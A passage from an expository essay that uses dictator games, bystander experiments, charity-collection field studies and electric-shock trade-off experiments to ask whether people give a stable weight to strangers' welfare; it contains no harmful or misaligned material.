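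Darley and Batson observe that the students were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so stopping to help would also have let the experimenter down. Some students who walked on seemed agitated afterwards, and Darley and Batson think conflict explains their behaviour better than callousness does. A student in that position is weighing two people's interests against each other, so his choice is even weaker evidence of how he weighs other people's interests against his own.

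Hurry could also lower s. In interviews after the experiment, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as possibly in need of help, but some said they had not realised this as they passed him. If a student puts the chance of real need at 10%, the threshold is 0.2 even when stopping costs only $2. If it never occurs to him that the man might need help, he lacks what Kitcher calls discernment, and walking past implies nothing about w. However, the students gave these accounts afterwards, and a student who had realised might also deny it out of embarrassment.

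The bystander results allow a similar explanation. If four other witnesses each have a 31% chance of acting, there is only about a 23% chance (0.69⁴) that none of them acts and the victim depends on the student's report. Suppose the embarrassment of reporting is as bad for her as losing $10, and help is worth $1,000 to the victim. She would report if the weight she gives the victim's interests, relative to her own, is at least 0.01 when she is alone, or about 0.04 when there are four others. Someone with a weight of 0.02 would go for help only if she were alone.

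The students probably didn't reason like this. Darley and Latané asked them whether they had thought about the other listeners, and those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but had not acted differently because of them. If the students really didn't think the number of listeners mattered, but it affected what they did anyway, they come close to being inconsistent by their own standards. But a student who compared the two choices side by side might well say that a lone witness has a greater duty to act, and stand by it. The weight she gives to the victim's welfare would then be context-sensitive without being inconsistent.

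Darley and Latané also suggest that members of a group share any blame. The weight w, as researchers measure it, includes concern for reputation, so sharing the blame would lower a student's measured weight even if she cared about the victim just as much. Some of the students may not have made a choice at all. When the experimenter came to end the session, those who had stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané think they were still undecided. If so, their inaction does not reveal a preference for not helping.

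The weight w is unstable only if a person who understands the victim's need gives it less weight while the cost of helping and the good it would do stay the same. Darley and Batson suggest that hurry delayed either the students' recognition of the man's distress or the empathy that usually follows it. A delay in empathy would be a fall in w. We can't tell from their experiment which was delayed, and each student met the man only once. To see whether w changes, researchers need several choices from the same person, with the cost and the benefit stated each time. This is much easier to arrange with choices about money than with a staged emergency.

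## Dividing money with a stranger

The *dictator game*, an experiment from economics, meets these requirements. One participant, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it to pass to a second participant, who has no say. In a typical version, the dictator has $10, the two are anonymous, and each dollar she passes costs her a dollar. A dictator who cared only about her own earnings would keep all $10.

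*Dictator games* (Engel 2011) pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that 64% of dictators gave something, and that the average gift was 28.3% of the money. *Taking games* (Flage 2025) cites these figures and found a similar average of 27.5% in a more recent meta-analysis.

These gifts imply very high weights. If a dollar benefits both people equally, giving one away makes sense only if w is at least 1. That is ten times the minimum weight implied by a rescuer's accepting a 5% chance of dying, and more than 2,500 times the maximum implied by someone's knowingly declining to spend $5,500 to save a life. Keeping everything implies only that w is at most 1, which is consistent with the choices of the rescuer, the person who declines and nearly everybody else.

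Someone who gives $2 and keeps $8 is harder to describe. Her weight on the stranger's money is at least 1 for the first two dollars and at most 1 for the third. The only single weight that fits is exactly 1, but then she wouldn't care how the money was divided. Economists therefore usually let the weight depend on how much each person already has. The question is then whether she ranks the possible divisions in a consistent order.

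### Testing for a steady order

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested this with 176 economics students. Each student made eight decisions, or eleven in the last session, about how to divide 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous student. Each token was worth 1 to 4 points, at 10 cents a point, and was often worth a different amount to the student who kept it than to the student who received it. Depending on the decision, giving the other student a dollar cost between 25 cents and $4. The experimenter picked one decision at random and paid both students accordingly.

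GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, rules out certain contradictions between such decisions. Suppose a student has 75 tokens, each worth 20 cents if she keeps it and 10 cents if she passes it to the other person. She passes 60, which leaves her with $3 and the other person with $6. In a second decision, she again has 75 tokens, but the two values are swapped. She passes 15, which leaves her with $6 and the other person with $3. In each decision, she could have had the division she chose in the other, with 15 tokens left over. She therefore reveals in the first decision that she strictly prefers $3 for herself and $6 for the other person to the reverse, and in the second that she strictly prefers the opposite.

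The axiom also forbids longer cycles, in which A is revealed to be at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and C strictly better than A. The economist Hal Varian, building on work by Sydney Afriat, showed that choices from budgets like these obey the axiom if and only if some well-behaved ranking could have produced them. A well-behaved ranking must, among other things, be convex, which roughly means that the more the other person has and the less the student has, the less she will sacrifice to give him another dollar.

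Of the 176 students, 158 (90%) never violated the axiom. Another 14 violated it so slightly that a tiny change to their choices would have removed the contradiction. Andreoni and Miller consider one of the remaining four cases too mild to count, so they conclude that 98% of the students chose consistently.

This test is hard to pass by chance. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 students who answered at random, and 78% failed with eight decisions and 95% with eleven. They also simulated students whose answers to each question came from randomly chosen real students. Of these, 76% failed with eight decisions and 86% with eleven, so real students passed because each student's answers were consistent with one another, and not just because everyone answered similarly. The experiment, which used real money, is the best evidence so far that concern for strangers can follow a stable pattern.

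### Consistent givers without a single weight

Three simple rules perfectly described 43% of the students. Some kept everything, some always made the two payoffs equal, and some gave each token to whoever would get more from it. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest rule. The table shows how many students fitted each rule, and how someone following it would divide 40 tokens when giving is expensive and when it is cheap.

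| Rule | Exact fit | Exact or nearest fit | Giving $1 costs $3 | Giving $3 costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 40 students (23%) | 47% | $12 for self, $0 for other | $4 for self, $0 for other |
| Equal payoffs | 25 students (14%) | 30% | $3 each | $3 each |
| Largest total | 11 students (6%) | 22% | $12 for self, $0 for other | $0 for self, $12 for other |

A student who follows the first rule can have w = 0 throughout, and one who follows the third can have w = 1. No single weight describes an equal splitter's choices. When giving is expensive, she gives up $9 to bring the other person $3, so her weight is at least 3. When giving is cheap, she gives up $1 to bring him $3 and then stops, although another dollar would bring him another $3, so her weight at that point is at most 1/3. Her weight falls by a factor of at least nine between the two cases, even though she satisfies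 the axiom perfectly and could explain her rule in one sentence.

The table also shows that any ranking of these students by generosity depends on the price of giving. Students who maximise the total give more than equal splitters when giving is cheap and less when it is expensive.

Some students also seemed to have negative weights. In the last session, 34 students made five more decisions. The number of tokens each person held was fixed, and the student chose how much a token was worth to both people, from 0 to 10 cents. In the decision least favourable to the student, the student had 10 tokens and the other person had 130, so a value of 10 cents would pay $1 to the student and $13 to the other person. Seven students chose a lower value, averaging 5 cents. Someone who chooses 5 cents gives up $0.50 to reduce the other person's payment by $6.50, which makes sense only if w is below about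 −0.08. Eight of the 34 chose a reduced value at least once. Only four of those eight could still have had a convex ranking that includes a dislike of falling too far behind.

Participants made all of these decisions in one sitting, under one set of instructions. Andreoni and Miller deliberately kept the setting fixed and expected preferences to shift with features such as anonymity and framing. Their result therefore resembles the steadiness that Delton and colleagues found within a questionnaire, although it comes from a stricter test with real stakes.

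### Adding an option to take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, varied the dictator's options. Students at the University of Maryland received $5 each, and the dictators received another $5. In the baseline treatment, a dictator could give the other student any part of that second $5, in steps of 50 cents. In a second treatment the dictator could also take $1 from the other student, and in a third she could take up to $5. A fourth treatment matched the third, except that both students first earned their money by spending half an hour preparing mail for a charity.

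| Treatment | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A fall in the average transfer would not be surprising, because some students who gave nothing in the baseline would presumably have liked to take. The fall in the share of givers is much stranger. A student who gives $1 in the baseline has chosen $9 for herself and $6 for the other student over $10 and $5. If she took $1 instead, she would have $11 and the other student $4. She would then be richer and the other student poorer than at $10 and $5, so on any well-behaved ranking she should be at least as willing to give up a dollar as she was there. She should therefore still give $1 even when she is allowed to take, and the new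 option should affect only the 29% who gave nothing.

A less orderly ranking could explain a switch from giving $1 to taking $1. But no fixed ranking of the payoffs could explain a switch from giving $1 to giving nothing, because she could have given nothing before and chose not to. That second switch would be the same kind of reversal as Erna's with the apple.

The samples were small, and the 95% interval for the difference between the first two treatments runs from about 13 to 59 percentage points. Each student took part in only one treatment, so we cannot observe anyone changing her mind. An earlier experiment by Nicholas Bardsley, which let dictators give up to seven units of money or take up to two, had similar results, according to List. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of an option to take. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game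 experiments*, repeated the analysis but disagreed with Engel about how to code the relevant experiments. They found that the option reduced giving by an amount that was both significant and large enough to matter.

When giving a dollar costs exactly a dollar, the decision depends on whether w is above or below 1, so a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 could turn a giver into a taker. Kitcher's pizza owner is in a similar position at θ = 0.7. Small changes in w could explain List's results if most students had weights close to 1. Such students would follow the largest-total rule, but only 22% of Andreoni and Miller's students came closest to that rule, while the share of givers fell by 61 percentage points between List's first and third treatments. This suggests that many of the weights moved a long way, though the comparison is rough because the students came from different universities.

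List's explanation is that the options affect which norms people think apply. In the baseline, giving nothing is the most selfish choice. When someone can also take $5, giving nothing is in the middle of the range and looks quite decent. Suppose giving nothing in the baseline makes her feel as bad as losing $2 would, and giving $1 removes that feeling. She gives the dollar. If giving nothing feels only as bad as losing 50 cents when taking is possible, she keeps her money. Her concern for the other student might be the same in both cases, or she might have none.

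The third treatment partly fits this account. Half of the dictators took at least $4.50, but List reports that many still avoided the most selfish option. When the money was earned, 66% neither gave nor took. The effect of earning is easy to defend, since many people think that someone who has worked for $5 has a stronger claim to it. Giving less because one could have taken money is harder to defend, since an unused option to take changes neither what the other student has nor what he deserves. Still, a student who saw her two choices side by side might say that she gives when it would be mean not to, and that what counts as mean depends on her other options. If she stands by that, she is consistent by her own standards, but her gift in the baseline was not a good measure of how much the other student's $5 or $6 mattered to her.

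### Money that starts with the other person

List's experiment added new outcomes the dictator could choose, while Flage's meta-analysis covers a change in the starting point that leaves the possible outcomes the same. In what Flage calls the taking game, the recipient starts with the $10 and the dictator decides how much to take. A dictator who takes $7 ends up with the same split as one who starts with $10 and gives away $3.

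The analysis covers 39 experiments and 7,262 decisions. On average, dictators left the recipient 35.5% of the money in the taking game and 27.5% in the ordinary version, a difference of 80 cents out of $10. This effect is fairly small relative to how much individuals vary (about a quarter of a standard deviation). It was larger when participants had earned the money or when the recipient was a charity. Results varied between studies, and in a few of them recipients received less in the taking game.

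Most of these experiments compare different groups of people, but a few gave both versions to the same people. Flage reports that Korenok, Millner and Razzolini did this in a 2014 study with 106 participants and found that recipients got significantly more in the taking game. Bardsley found no significant difference among 29 participants. The larger study is fairly direct evidence that a person's implied weight can depend on who holds the money at the start.

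A reluctance to take can explain why taking makes dictators less generous in List's study but more generous in Flage's. In the taking game, the dictator has to take to get anything, so her reluctance leaves more for the recipient. In List's game, she can avoid taking by doing nothing, and she may feel that this is generous enough.

Some evidence suggests that people would defend the distinction. In a later experiment by Korenok and colleagues, most dictators preferred a giving game to a taking game with the same possible payoffs, and would sacrifice a substantial part of their money to avoid taking, presumably because they thought the difference mattered. Flage also mentions two less flattering explanations. Dictators may experience a gift as a loss but money they fail to take as only a missed gain, or they may tend to leave things as they are. Someone who learned that her choice depended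 on where the experimenter first put the money might not want to defend it.

### Giving outside the laboratory

Participants in a laboratory know that someone is studying them, and the instructions draw their attention to sharing. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer avoided both problems in a Las Vegas experiment, which the online essay *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes. An actor approached people waiting alone at a bus stop, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered them $20 in casino chips that he had no time to use. A second actor stood nearby, talking on the phone, so they had a stranger to share the chips with.

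In Engel's meta-analysis, 64% of dictators give, but Winking and Mizer's article, *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, reports that none did. Their result is not evidence of indifference to strangers, since even someone who valued a stranger's gain at 0.9 times their own would keep all the chips.

A reader's comment on Decision Science News (2013) raises another problem: laboratory instructions introduce the second person and make it explicit that the dictator may share. At the bus stop, the other person was just a stranger who happened to be there. Winking and Mizer also ran an announced version near a casino, in which they gave participants one envelope marked "KEEP" and another marked "GIVE", according to a passage of theirs quoted in *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a discussion of the essay. People at the bus stop had no such envelopes, and some of them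 may never have thought of sharing. If so, we can't infer anything about w from their choice, just as we can't from that of a hurried student who didn't realise that the man in the doorway might need help.

Stoop (2014), in *From the lab to the field*, got the opposite result in an experiment with envelopes of money. Erasmus Magazine's *‘If I ask for permission, I won’t get it’* describes one group of students in a laboratory and three groups of members of the public, who took part in a laboratory, received instructions at home, or received what looked like a misdelivered letter. Each envelope contained two €5 notes, so people could send back all, half or none of the money. Generosity was equally high in all four groups, although those who received the letter did not know they were in an experiment.

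Knowing about the experiment therefore can't be the only reason people give. The two field studies differ in several other ways, including ownership. The man at the bus stop had given his chips away, whereas a misdelivered letter still belongs to somebody else. Keeping the €10 is a kind of taking, and people leave more for others when they would have to take from them. Ownership can't be the whole explanation if the participants in Stoop's laboratory regarded the money as their own, since they were just as generous. But the difference makes it unsafe to treat either study as *the* field result, because a household that returns a stranger's letter might well keep chips that a stranger had given away.

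### From one game to another

If Andreoni and Miller measured something general, their results should predict what happens in other games. They tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. From their students' choices about tokens, they predicted that between 6% and 22% of decisions would be cooperative. In their earlier experiment, in which different people played 200 rounds with changing partners, 20% were. The prediction was correct, though the range was wide enough to make that fairly likely.

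They also looked at public goods games, in which group members can pay into a fund that benefits everyone in the group. The predictions roughly matched what people paid in the first round, but by the last round people were paying less. The players may have come to care less about one another's welfare, or they may have noticed that others were paying little and stopped feeling obliged to pay. Only the first explanation would mean that w fell while the situation stayed the same.

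Anonymity also affects how much people give. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23% of the money when giving a dollar cost a dollar, close to the results of several earlier experiments. But two prominent studies used a double-blind procedure, which prevents even the experimenters from knowing who gave what, and found averages of only 9.2% and 15%. Andreoni and Miller left these out of their comparison because the procedure seemed to change the environment significantly. That is reasonable for modeling ordinary dictator games. But the recipient's payoff depends on the gift in the same way under both procedures, so the lower averages suggest that some of the usual generosity is meant for the experimenters to see.

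Averages like these can change while the differences between individuals persist. If the option to take made all of List's students less generous by the same amount, the 10% who still gave would be the same people who gave most in the baseline. List's experiment can't show whether this happened, because each student played only once. Andreoni and Miller predicted how groups would behave in other games, not individuals, so their results don't show whether individual differences persist either. Even if people's preferences stayed the same, their order from most to least generous could change, because a change in the price of giving is enough to reverse the order of someone who splits the money equally and someone who maximises the total.

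## Avoiding requests to give

A dictator game forces the dictator to decide how to divide the money. Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid such decisions. They cross the street before they reach a beggar, or let the phone ring. If someone gives when a collector asks her but goes out of her way to avoid collectors, her giving suggests more concern for others than her avoidance does.

### Shoppers who changed doors

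Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, measured both at a supermarket near Boston. Over four days in December 2009, bell ringers collecting for the Salvation Army stood at one of the two main doors or at both. Half the time, they rang their bells without speaking or trying to make eye contact. The rest of the time, they tried to catch each shopper's eye, wished them a merry Christmas and said, "Please give today." Observers in parked cars counted the adults going in and out.

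| Collectors | Givers per 23 minutes | Donations per 92 minutes | Traffic at the door that always had a collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door, silent | 7.4 | $30 | (baseline) |
| Both doors, silent | 12.4 | $63 | −2% |
| One door, asking | 11.5 | $51 | −33% |
| Both doors, asking | 19.0 | $91 | −25% |

When a collector stood at one door, asking aloud raised the number of givers by 55% and the money given by 69%. It also drove away a third of the people who would have used that door. Hardly any of them seem to have moved to the other main door, and most apparently went round the corner to a third door, which led in through a recycling area.

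The researchers hadn't realised that shoppers could get in that way, so they didn't count those who did, and inferred the number from the drop in traffic at the main doors. They returned in the summer of 2013 and counted shoppers with no collectors present. Traffic through the main doors hardly differed between the time slots used for the four conditions, so timing probably didn't cause the drop in December. A replication in Anchorage, Alaska, also found that shoppers avoided a collector who spoke, though fewer of them did. The avoidance disappeared when the temperature fell to about 0°F and a detour became unpleasant.

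Counts of passers-by can't show whether the people who avoided the collector would otherwise have given. Andreoni and colleagues infer that most of them would not have, because the speaking collector still raised a lot of money when she was easy to avoid. If so, the typical avoider preferred walking an extra 70 feet to saying no. At local wages, the time for that walk was worth about 8 cents.

No value of w explains the detour. A shopper who doesn't care about the charity's beneficiaries can walk past the collector without giving, and one who does care can give. If only her own money and their welfare mattered to her, an opportunity to give could never make her worse off, so she wouldn't pay even 8 cents to escape it. A weight that varies is a different problem, because a rescue and a refusal each fit some value of w, even if no single value fits both.

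### Gifts made under pressure

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) describes a door-to-door collection in which some households received a warning. One group found a flyer on the doorknob with the exact time of the visit, and another found a flyer with a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick. The AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States* lists 3,432 households in the first group, 1,070 in the second and 3,166 with no flyer.

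The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9–25%, and the version with the box reduced giving by 28–42% (figures quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, 2011). The drop in giving came mainly from gifts under $10, according to the 2009 working paper by DellaVigna and colleagues. This suggests that many small donors gave reluctantly, while larger donors mostly wanted to give.

People may also avoid a collector because answering the door takes time or feels unsafe. DellaVigna and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment to estimate how much people valued their time. They then estimated that refusing a collector felt as bad as losing $3.80 if the charity was in the same state and $1.40 if it was elsewhere.

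When refusing feels that bad, we can infer less from a gift. Suppose a householder thinks the collector expects $5, and giving nothing would feel like losing $3.80. Giving $5 then makes sense if 5w − 5 is at least −3.80, so w need only be 0.24 instead of 1. If the collector seems to expect $3, even someone with w = 0 will give it, but would rather not have been asked. DellaVigna and colleagues calculate that their campaigns left potential donors worse off on average.

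In "Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving" (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier recommend letting households opt out of door-to-door fundraising. They expect their results to apply to other high-pressure appeals, such as telephone campaigns, but less to letters. Someone could therefore give at the door and throw away a letter from the same charity, even though she cares about the cause equally both times.

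### Paying to leave unseen

*What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) provides evidence about the same person in both situations. Dictators at Carnegie Mellon University first decided how to divide $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered them $9 to leave, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never find out that there had been a game. In one version of the second study, the receiver would not find out even if the dictator stayed. Any gift would arrive with a note thanking the receiver for their time, as if it were part of the payment for an earlier task.

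| Experiment | Dictators who planned to give | All who left for $9 | Planned givers who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 9 of 27 |
| Second study, receiver learns of the game | 16 of 21 | 9 of 21 | 8 of 16 |
| Second study, receiver never learns of it | 13 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 0 of 13 |

No value of w makes leaving the dictator's best choice. Leaving is worth 9 to the dictator, while keeping everything is worth 10 and giving $1 is worth 9 + w. Counting norms and reputation as part of w doesn't change this, because w multiplies what the receiver gains, and the receiver gains nothing if the dictator leaves.

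Across the two ordinary games, 43 of 61 dictators (70%) planned to give, but only 26 (43%) still gave once they could leave. Whether most of these people seem to have cared about the receiver's payoff therefore depends on whether we count the gifts they planned or the gifts they still made when they could leave. In Innovations for Poverty Action's *Avoiding the Ask*, one of the supermarket researchers similarly warns that looking only at giving shows half the picture.

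Dana and colleagues conclude that many dictators give what they think the receiver expects. They illustrate this with a formula for the dictator's satisfaction,

U = X − m − α|μ − m|,

where X is the money she starts with, m is her gift, μ is the gift she thinks the receiver expects, and α is how much she minds missing that target. Suppose X is $10 and μ is $5. If α is above 1, she gives $5. If it is between 0.2 and 1, she keeps everything but would pay $1 to leave. The receiver's welfare appears nowhere in the formula, yet it can produce an even split.

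It can't be the whole story, because 26 of the 43 planned givers stayed, and about half of the dictators gave something even when the receiver would never know. Adding a term wm for the receiver's gain shows what staying implies. A dictator who gives $5 gets 5 + 5w, compared with 9 for leaving, so w must be at least 0.8 if she turns down the offer. Before the offer, her gift was compatible with w = 0. (Some dictators may have stayed only because they didn't want to go back on a decision.)

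### Declining free information

People can also avoid a request by not finding out that anyone needs anything. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the baseline, participants knew that the other person would get $1 if they took the $6 and $5 if they took the $5. Only 26% took the $6, according to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*. In another treatment, the other person's payoffs might be swapped, which would make $6 the better choice for both. Participants could click a button to find out. Only 56% clicked, and 63% of participants took the $6.

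Giving up $1 to bring someone else $4 makes sense if w is at least 0.25, so 74% of the baseline group had weights at least that high. Clicking should have been valuable to them. If the two arrangements were equally likely, a participant with w = 0.5 would expect to gain the equivalent of 50 cents from clicking, since half the time she would learn that she could give up $1 for a gain worth $2 to her. People with weights below 0.25 would take the $6 either way, so they would have no reason to click or to avoid clicking. If weights were steady, about 74% or more of participants should have clicked.

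The result is robust. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided information about the consequences of their choices. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* reports that 55% of choices were altruistic when everyone knew the consequences, and 39% when people could avoid knowing. Among those who did look, 64% chose altruistically. These figures suggest that roughly four in ten of those who didn't look would have chosen altruistically if they had been told the payoffs.

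Why they didn't look is less clear. Vu and colleagues argue that selfishness is the main reason, partly because people who stay ignorant choose selfishly. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) reply that taking the larger payoff is sensible for anyone who hasn't looked, whatever her motives. Someone who didn't look because she was distracted or dislikes making trade-offs would also take it.

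In their own experiment, each participant made three kinds of decision. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% left the charity's payoff hidden. When they divided money between two charities, with nothing at stake for themselves, 20.4% left a payoff hidden. Even when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13.5% did so. Much of this ignorance therefore can't be an excuse for keeping money.

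Some participants probably stayed ignorant so that they could keep the money. In the decisions that involved their own money, 17% of participants chose the generous option when they could see the payoffs and the selfish option when they could avoid seeing them, while only 3% did the reverse. People who looked in both of the other situations made 41% of the decisions to stay ignorant when their own money was at stake. But only about half of these people switched from generous to selfish, and most of the others were selfish throughout. So roughly a fifth of the decisions to stay ignorant were clear cases of avoiding a fact to keep the money.

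Willingness to look also depends on the setting. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant in 14 studies, with a median of 44%. In one experiment, the share fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they saw the payoffs unless they opted out. The option to stay ignorant can also distort comparisons between recipients. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, it increased selfish choices by about 32 percentage points towards members of the participant's own party and 21 points towards members of the other party, so partisans seemed less partial to their own side.

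### Binding oneself to be generous

Some people may avoid information to keep themselves generous, rather than to find a way to be selfish. Grossman and Hua cite two studies in which some participants seem to have avoided learning the payoffs for this reason. Someone who has decided to help, for instance, might prefer not to know how much she is giving up, in case she is tempted to change her mind. Grossman and Hua describe this behaviour as rare and say that small changes in framing or incentives often make it disappear.

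People may restrict their own future choices to make themselves either more or less generous. Andreoni and colleagues interpret the supermarket detour as a shopper's attempt to limit her own generosity. In the parking lot, she decides how much she wants to give. She knows that if a collector looks at her and asks, she will give more than that or feel guilty, so she uses another door, much as a dieter stays away from chocolate cake. An observer who always treated the earlier decision as the real preference would favor the selfish plan at the supermarket and the generous one in the laboratory.

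### Pressure, guilt, inattention or a limit

Andreoni and colleagues favour this explanation, based on empathy and guilt, over one based on reputation. Their main argument is that shoppers made little effort to avoid a collector who wore a bright red apron and rang a bell but didn't speak, even though she gave them the same opportunity to look generous as one who asked. This isn't decisive, because ignoring a bell is less rude than ignoring a person who has just spoken to you. They acknowledge that social pressure could produce the same results if a spoken request exerts more of it than a bell does.

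Results from the private dictator game support the social pressure explanation. Dictators who kept the money knew that a stranger would get less because of them, yet almost none paid to escape the decision. But they also saw no face and heard no voice that might have stirred their feelings. Researchers could test the two explanations by putting an unattended screen with an emotional appeal at one door of a shop. If shoppers still went to another door when nobody could see them refuse, they would presumably be avoiding their own feelings.

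Inattention may explain a good part of the ignorance, but it can't explain why someone would walk 70 feet or give up a dollar. Asking people to choose actively whether to look doesn't show how much of the ignorance is due to inattention, because it makes accidental ignorance less likely and also makes ignorance a less convincing excuse. The decisions about two charities are a better test, since nobody making them needs an excuse for keeping money.

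A shopper may also avoid a collector because she has reached a limit on her giving that she would defend. If she has already given what she can afford this year, she has good reason not to face another request every time she buys milk. To identify such people, researchers would need to know what avoiders give elsewhere, or offer them a way to give privately when they choose.

These explanations have different implications for w. A shopper who has used up her budget may have a high and stable weight, while one who gives only to escape embarrassment may have a weight near zero at every door. A shopper's weight is unstable if her concern for the beneficiaries actually grows when someone looks at her and asks. In the parking lot, she might then prefer that it not grow, and an experiment can't determine whether that preference or the one she has when asked should count.

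## Trading money against another person's pain

Shoppers and players in dictator games decide whether someone else gets a little more money. People seem to care more when the other person could get hurt. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) compared how much money people would give up to spare a stranger from electric shocks with how much they would give up to spare themselves.

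The researchers sorted 160 adults into anonymous pairs, each with a decider and a receiver, and set the shocks to a level that each person found painful but not intolerable. The decider sat alone, knowing that her decisions would stay secret, and made 150–160 choices, such as £10 with 7 shocks or £15 with 10 shocks. The money was always for her, but the shocks were for her in half of the choices and for the receiver in the other half. At the end, the researchers carried out one of her choices.

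Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* gives the average prices per shock:

| | Shock to the decider | Shock to the stranger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay to prevent it | 20p | 40p | 2 |
| Would have to receive to add it | 30p | 50p | 1.7 |

Deciders hesitated longer when the shocks were for the receiver, and the most altruistic deciders took the longest. Carnegie medallists, by contrast, mostly say they acted without thinking.

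### From prices to a weight

The researchers fitted a model to these choices, which Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, explain. The value to the decider of choosing the more painful option is

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) is her aversion to harm, from 0 to 1. She has one κ for shocks to herself and another for shocks to the receiver. A second formula turns V into the probability that she chooses the more painful option,

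1/(1 + e^(−βV)),

where β measures how closely her choices follow V. When V is 0, she is equally likely to choose either option. The extra money per extra shock is then κ/(1 − κ), which is her price for a shock. With money in pounds, a price of 20p means that κ is about 0.17, and a price of 40p means that it is about 0.29.

If a shock is equally bad for both people, the decider's weight for the receiver's pain is the ratio of the two prices:

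w = [κ_other/(1 − κ_other)] / [κ_self/(1 − κ_self)].

The average prices give a w of 2 for preventing shocks and 1.7 for adding them. (Dividing one κ by the other would understate the first figure.) In Kitcher's formula, w = 2 means that θ is 1/3, so only a third of the decider's concern is for herself. This pattern, in which people demand more money to hurt someone else than to be hurt themselves, is called *hyperaltruism*.

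People seem to give others much less weight when only money is at stake. In the dictator game, a player who put a constant weight of 2 on the recipient would give away everything, but the average player gives away less than a third. Crockett's participants could also donate some of their winnings to charity, and on average they gave 20%. If the charity's beneficiaries needed the money at least as much as the participants did, keeping the rest implies a weight of at most 1 on the beneficiaries.

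Even with pain, people don't always give others more weight than themselves. In *Social redistribution of pain and money* (2015), Story, Vlaev and colleagues let people redistribute painful stimuli between themselves and others. On average, people tried to equalise the pain, as they did with money. Someone who always gave another person's pain twice as much weight as her own would have taken all of it herself. This suggests that the extra weight in Crockett's experiment has something to do with making money from the pain.

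### Whose pain and whose profit

Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, varied who got the money as well as who got the shock. Sixty-three people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with an average age of about 20, accepted or rejected offers of up to $2 that came with a shock of varying strength. They considered the same 100 offers in each of four conditions, in which the money and the shock each went either to the participant or to a stranger. The stranger was the next participant, who actually received the money and the shocks.

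The table shows what a single weight would predict. Suppose a particular shock is as bad for whoever receives it as losing $1. The middle columns give the smallest payment at which the decider should accept the offer, and the last column shows how often people accepted offers in each condition.

| Shock goes to | Money goes to | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
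| Decider | Decider | $1 | $1 | $1 | Most |
| Stranger | Decider | $0.50 | $1 | $2 | Fewer |
| Decider | Stranger | $2 | $1 | $0.50 | Fewest |
| Stranger | Stranger | $1 | $1 | $1 | Fewer |

The second row shows a replication of hyperaltruism. The third shows that people were less willing to suffer for a stranger's profit than for their own. These results are compatible, because profiting from someone else's pain and suffering for someone else's profit are different exchanges. But a single weight w on the stranger's welfare can't explain both, because the second row requires w to be above 1 and the third requires it to be below 1.

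Using separate weights for pain and money doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the decider gives the stranger's pain a weight of 2 and the stranger's money a weight of 0.5. She then demands $2 in the second and third rows, which is roughly right. But in the fourth row she should demand $4, because she exaggerates the stranger's pain and also discounts the stranger's money. So people should have rejected these offers most often, but they accepted more of them than of the offers in the third row. Any weights above 1 for the stranger's pain and below 1 for the stranger's money have the same problem. Assuming that people think shocks hurt strangers more doesn't help, since it has the same effect as a higher weight for the stranger's pain. People's choices seem to depend on who profits from whose pain.

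The Psychologist suggested that physical suffering triggers a kind of empathy that financial disadvantage doesn't. Yu and colleagues consider another explanation, that money feels less valuable when it comes from hurting somebody. If a decider values a pound earned this way at only 50p, she will demand twice as much to shock a stranger as to shock herself, even if her w is 1. A brain-imaging study by Crockett's group supports this. In more hyperaltruistic people, a region that responds to rewards reacted less to money from shocking others than to money from shocking themselves. The researchers found no region where hyperaltruism correlated with the difference between responses to others' pain and to one's own.

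A dislike of profiting from another person's pain can't fully explain people's choices, though. When the stranger received both the shock and the money, nobody profited at anyone else's expense, but people still accepted fewer offers for the stranger than for themselves. Volz and colleagues suggest that people may be cautious because they don't know how bad a shock is for someone else.

### Replacing gains with losses

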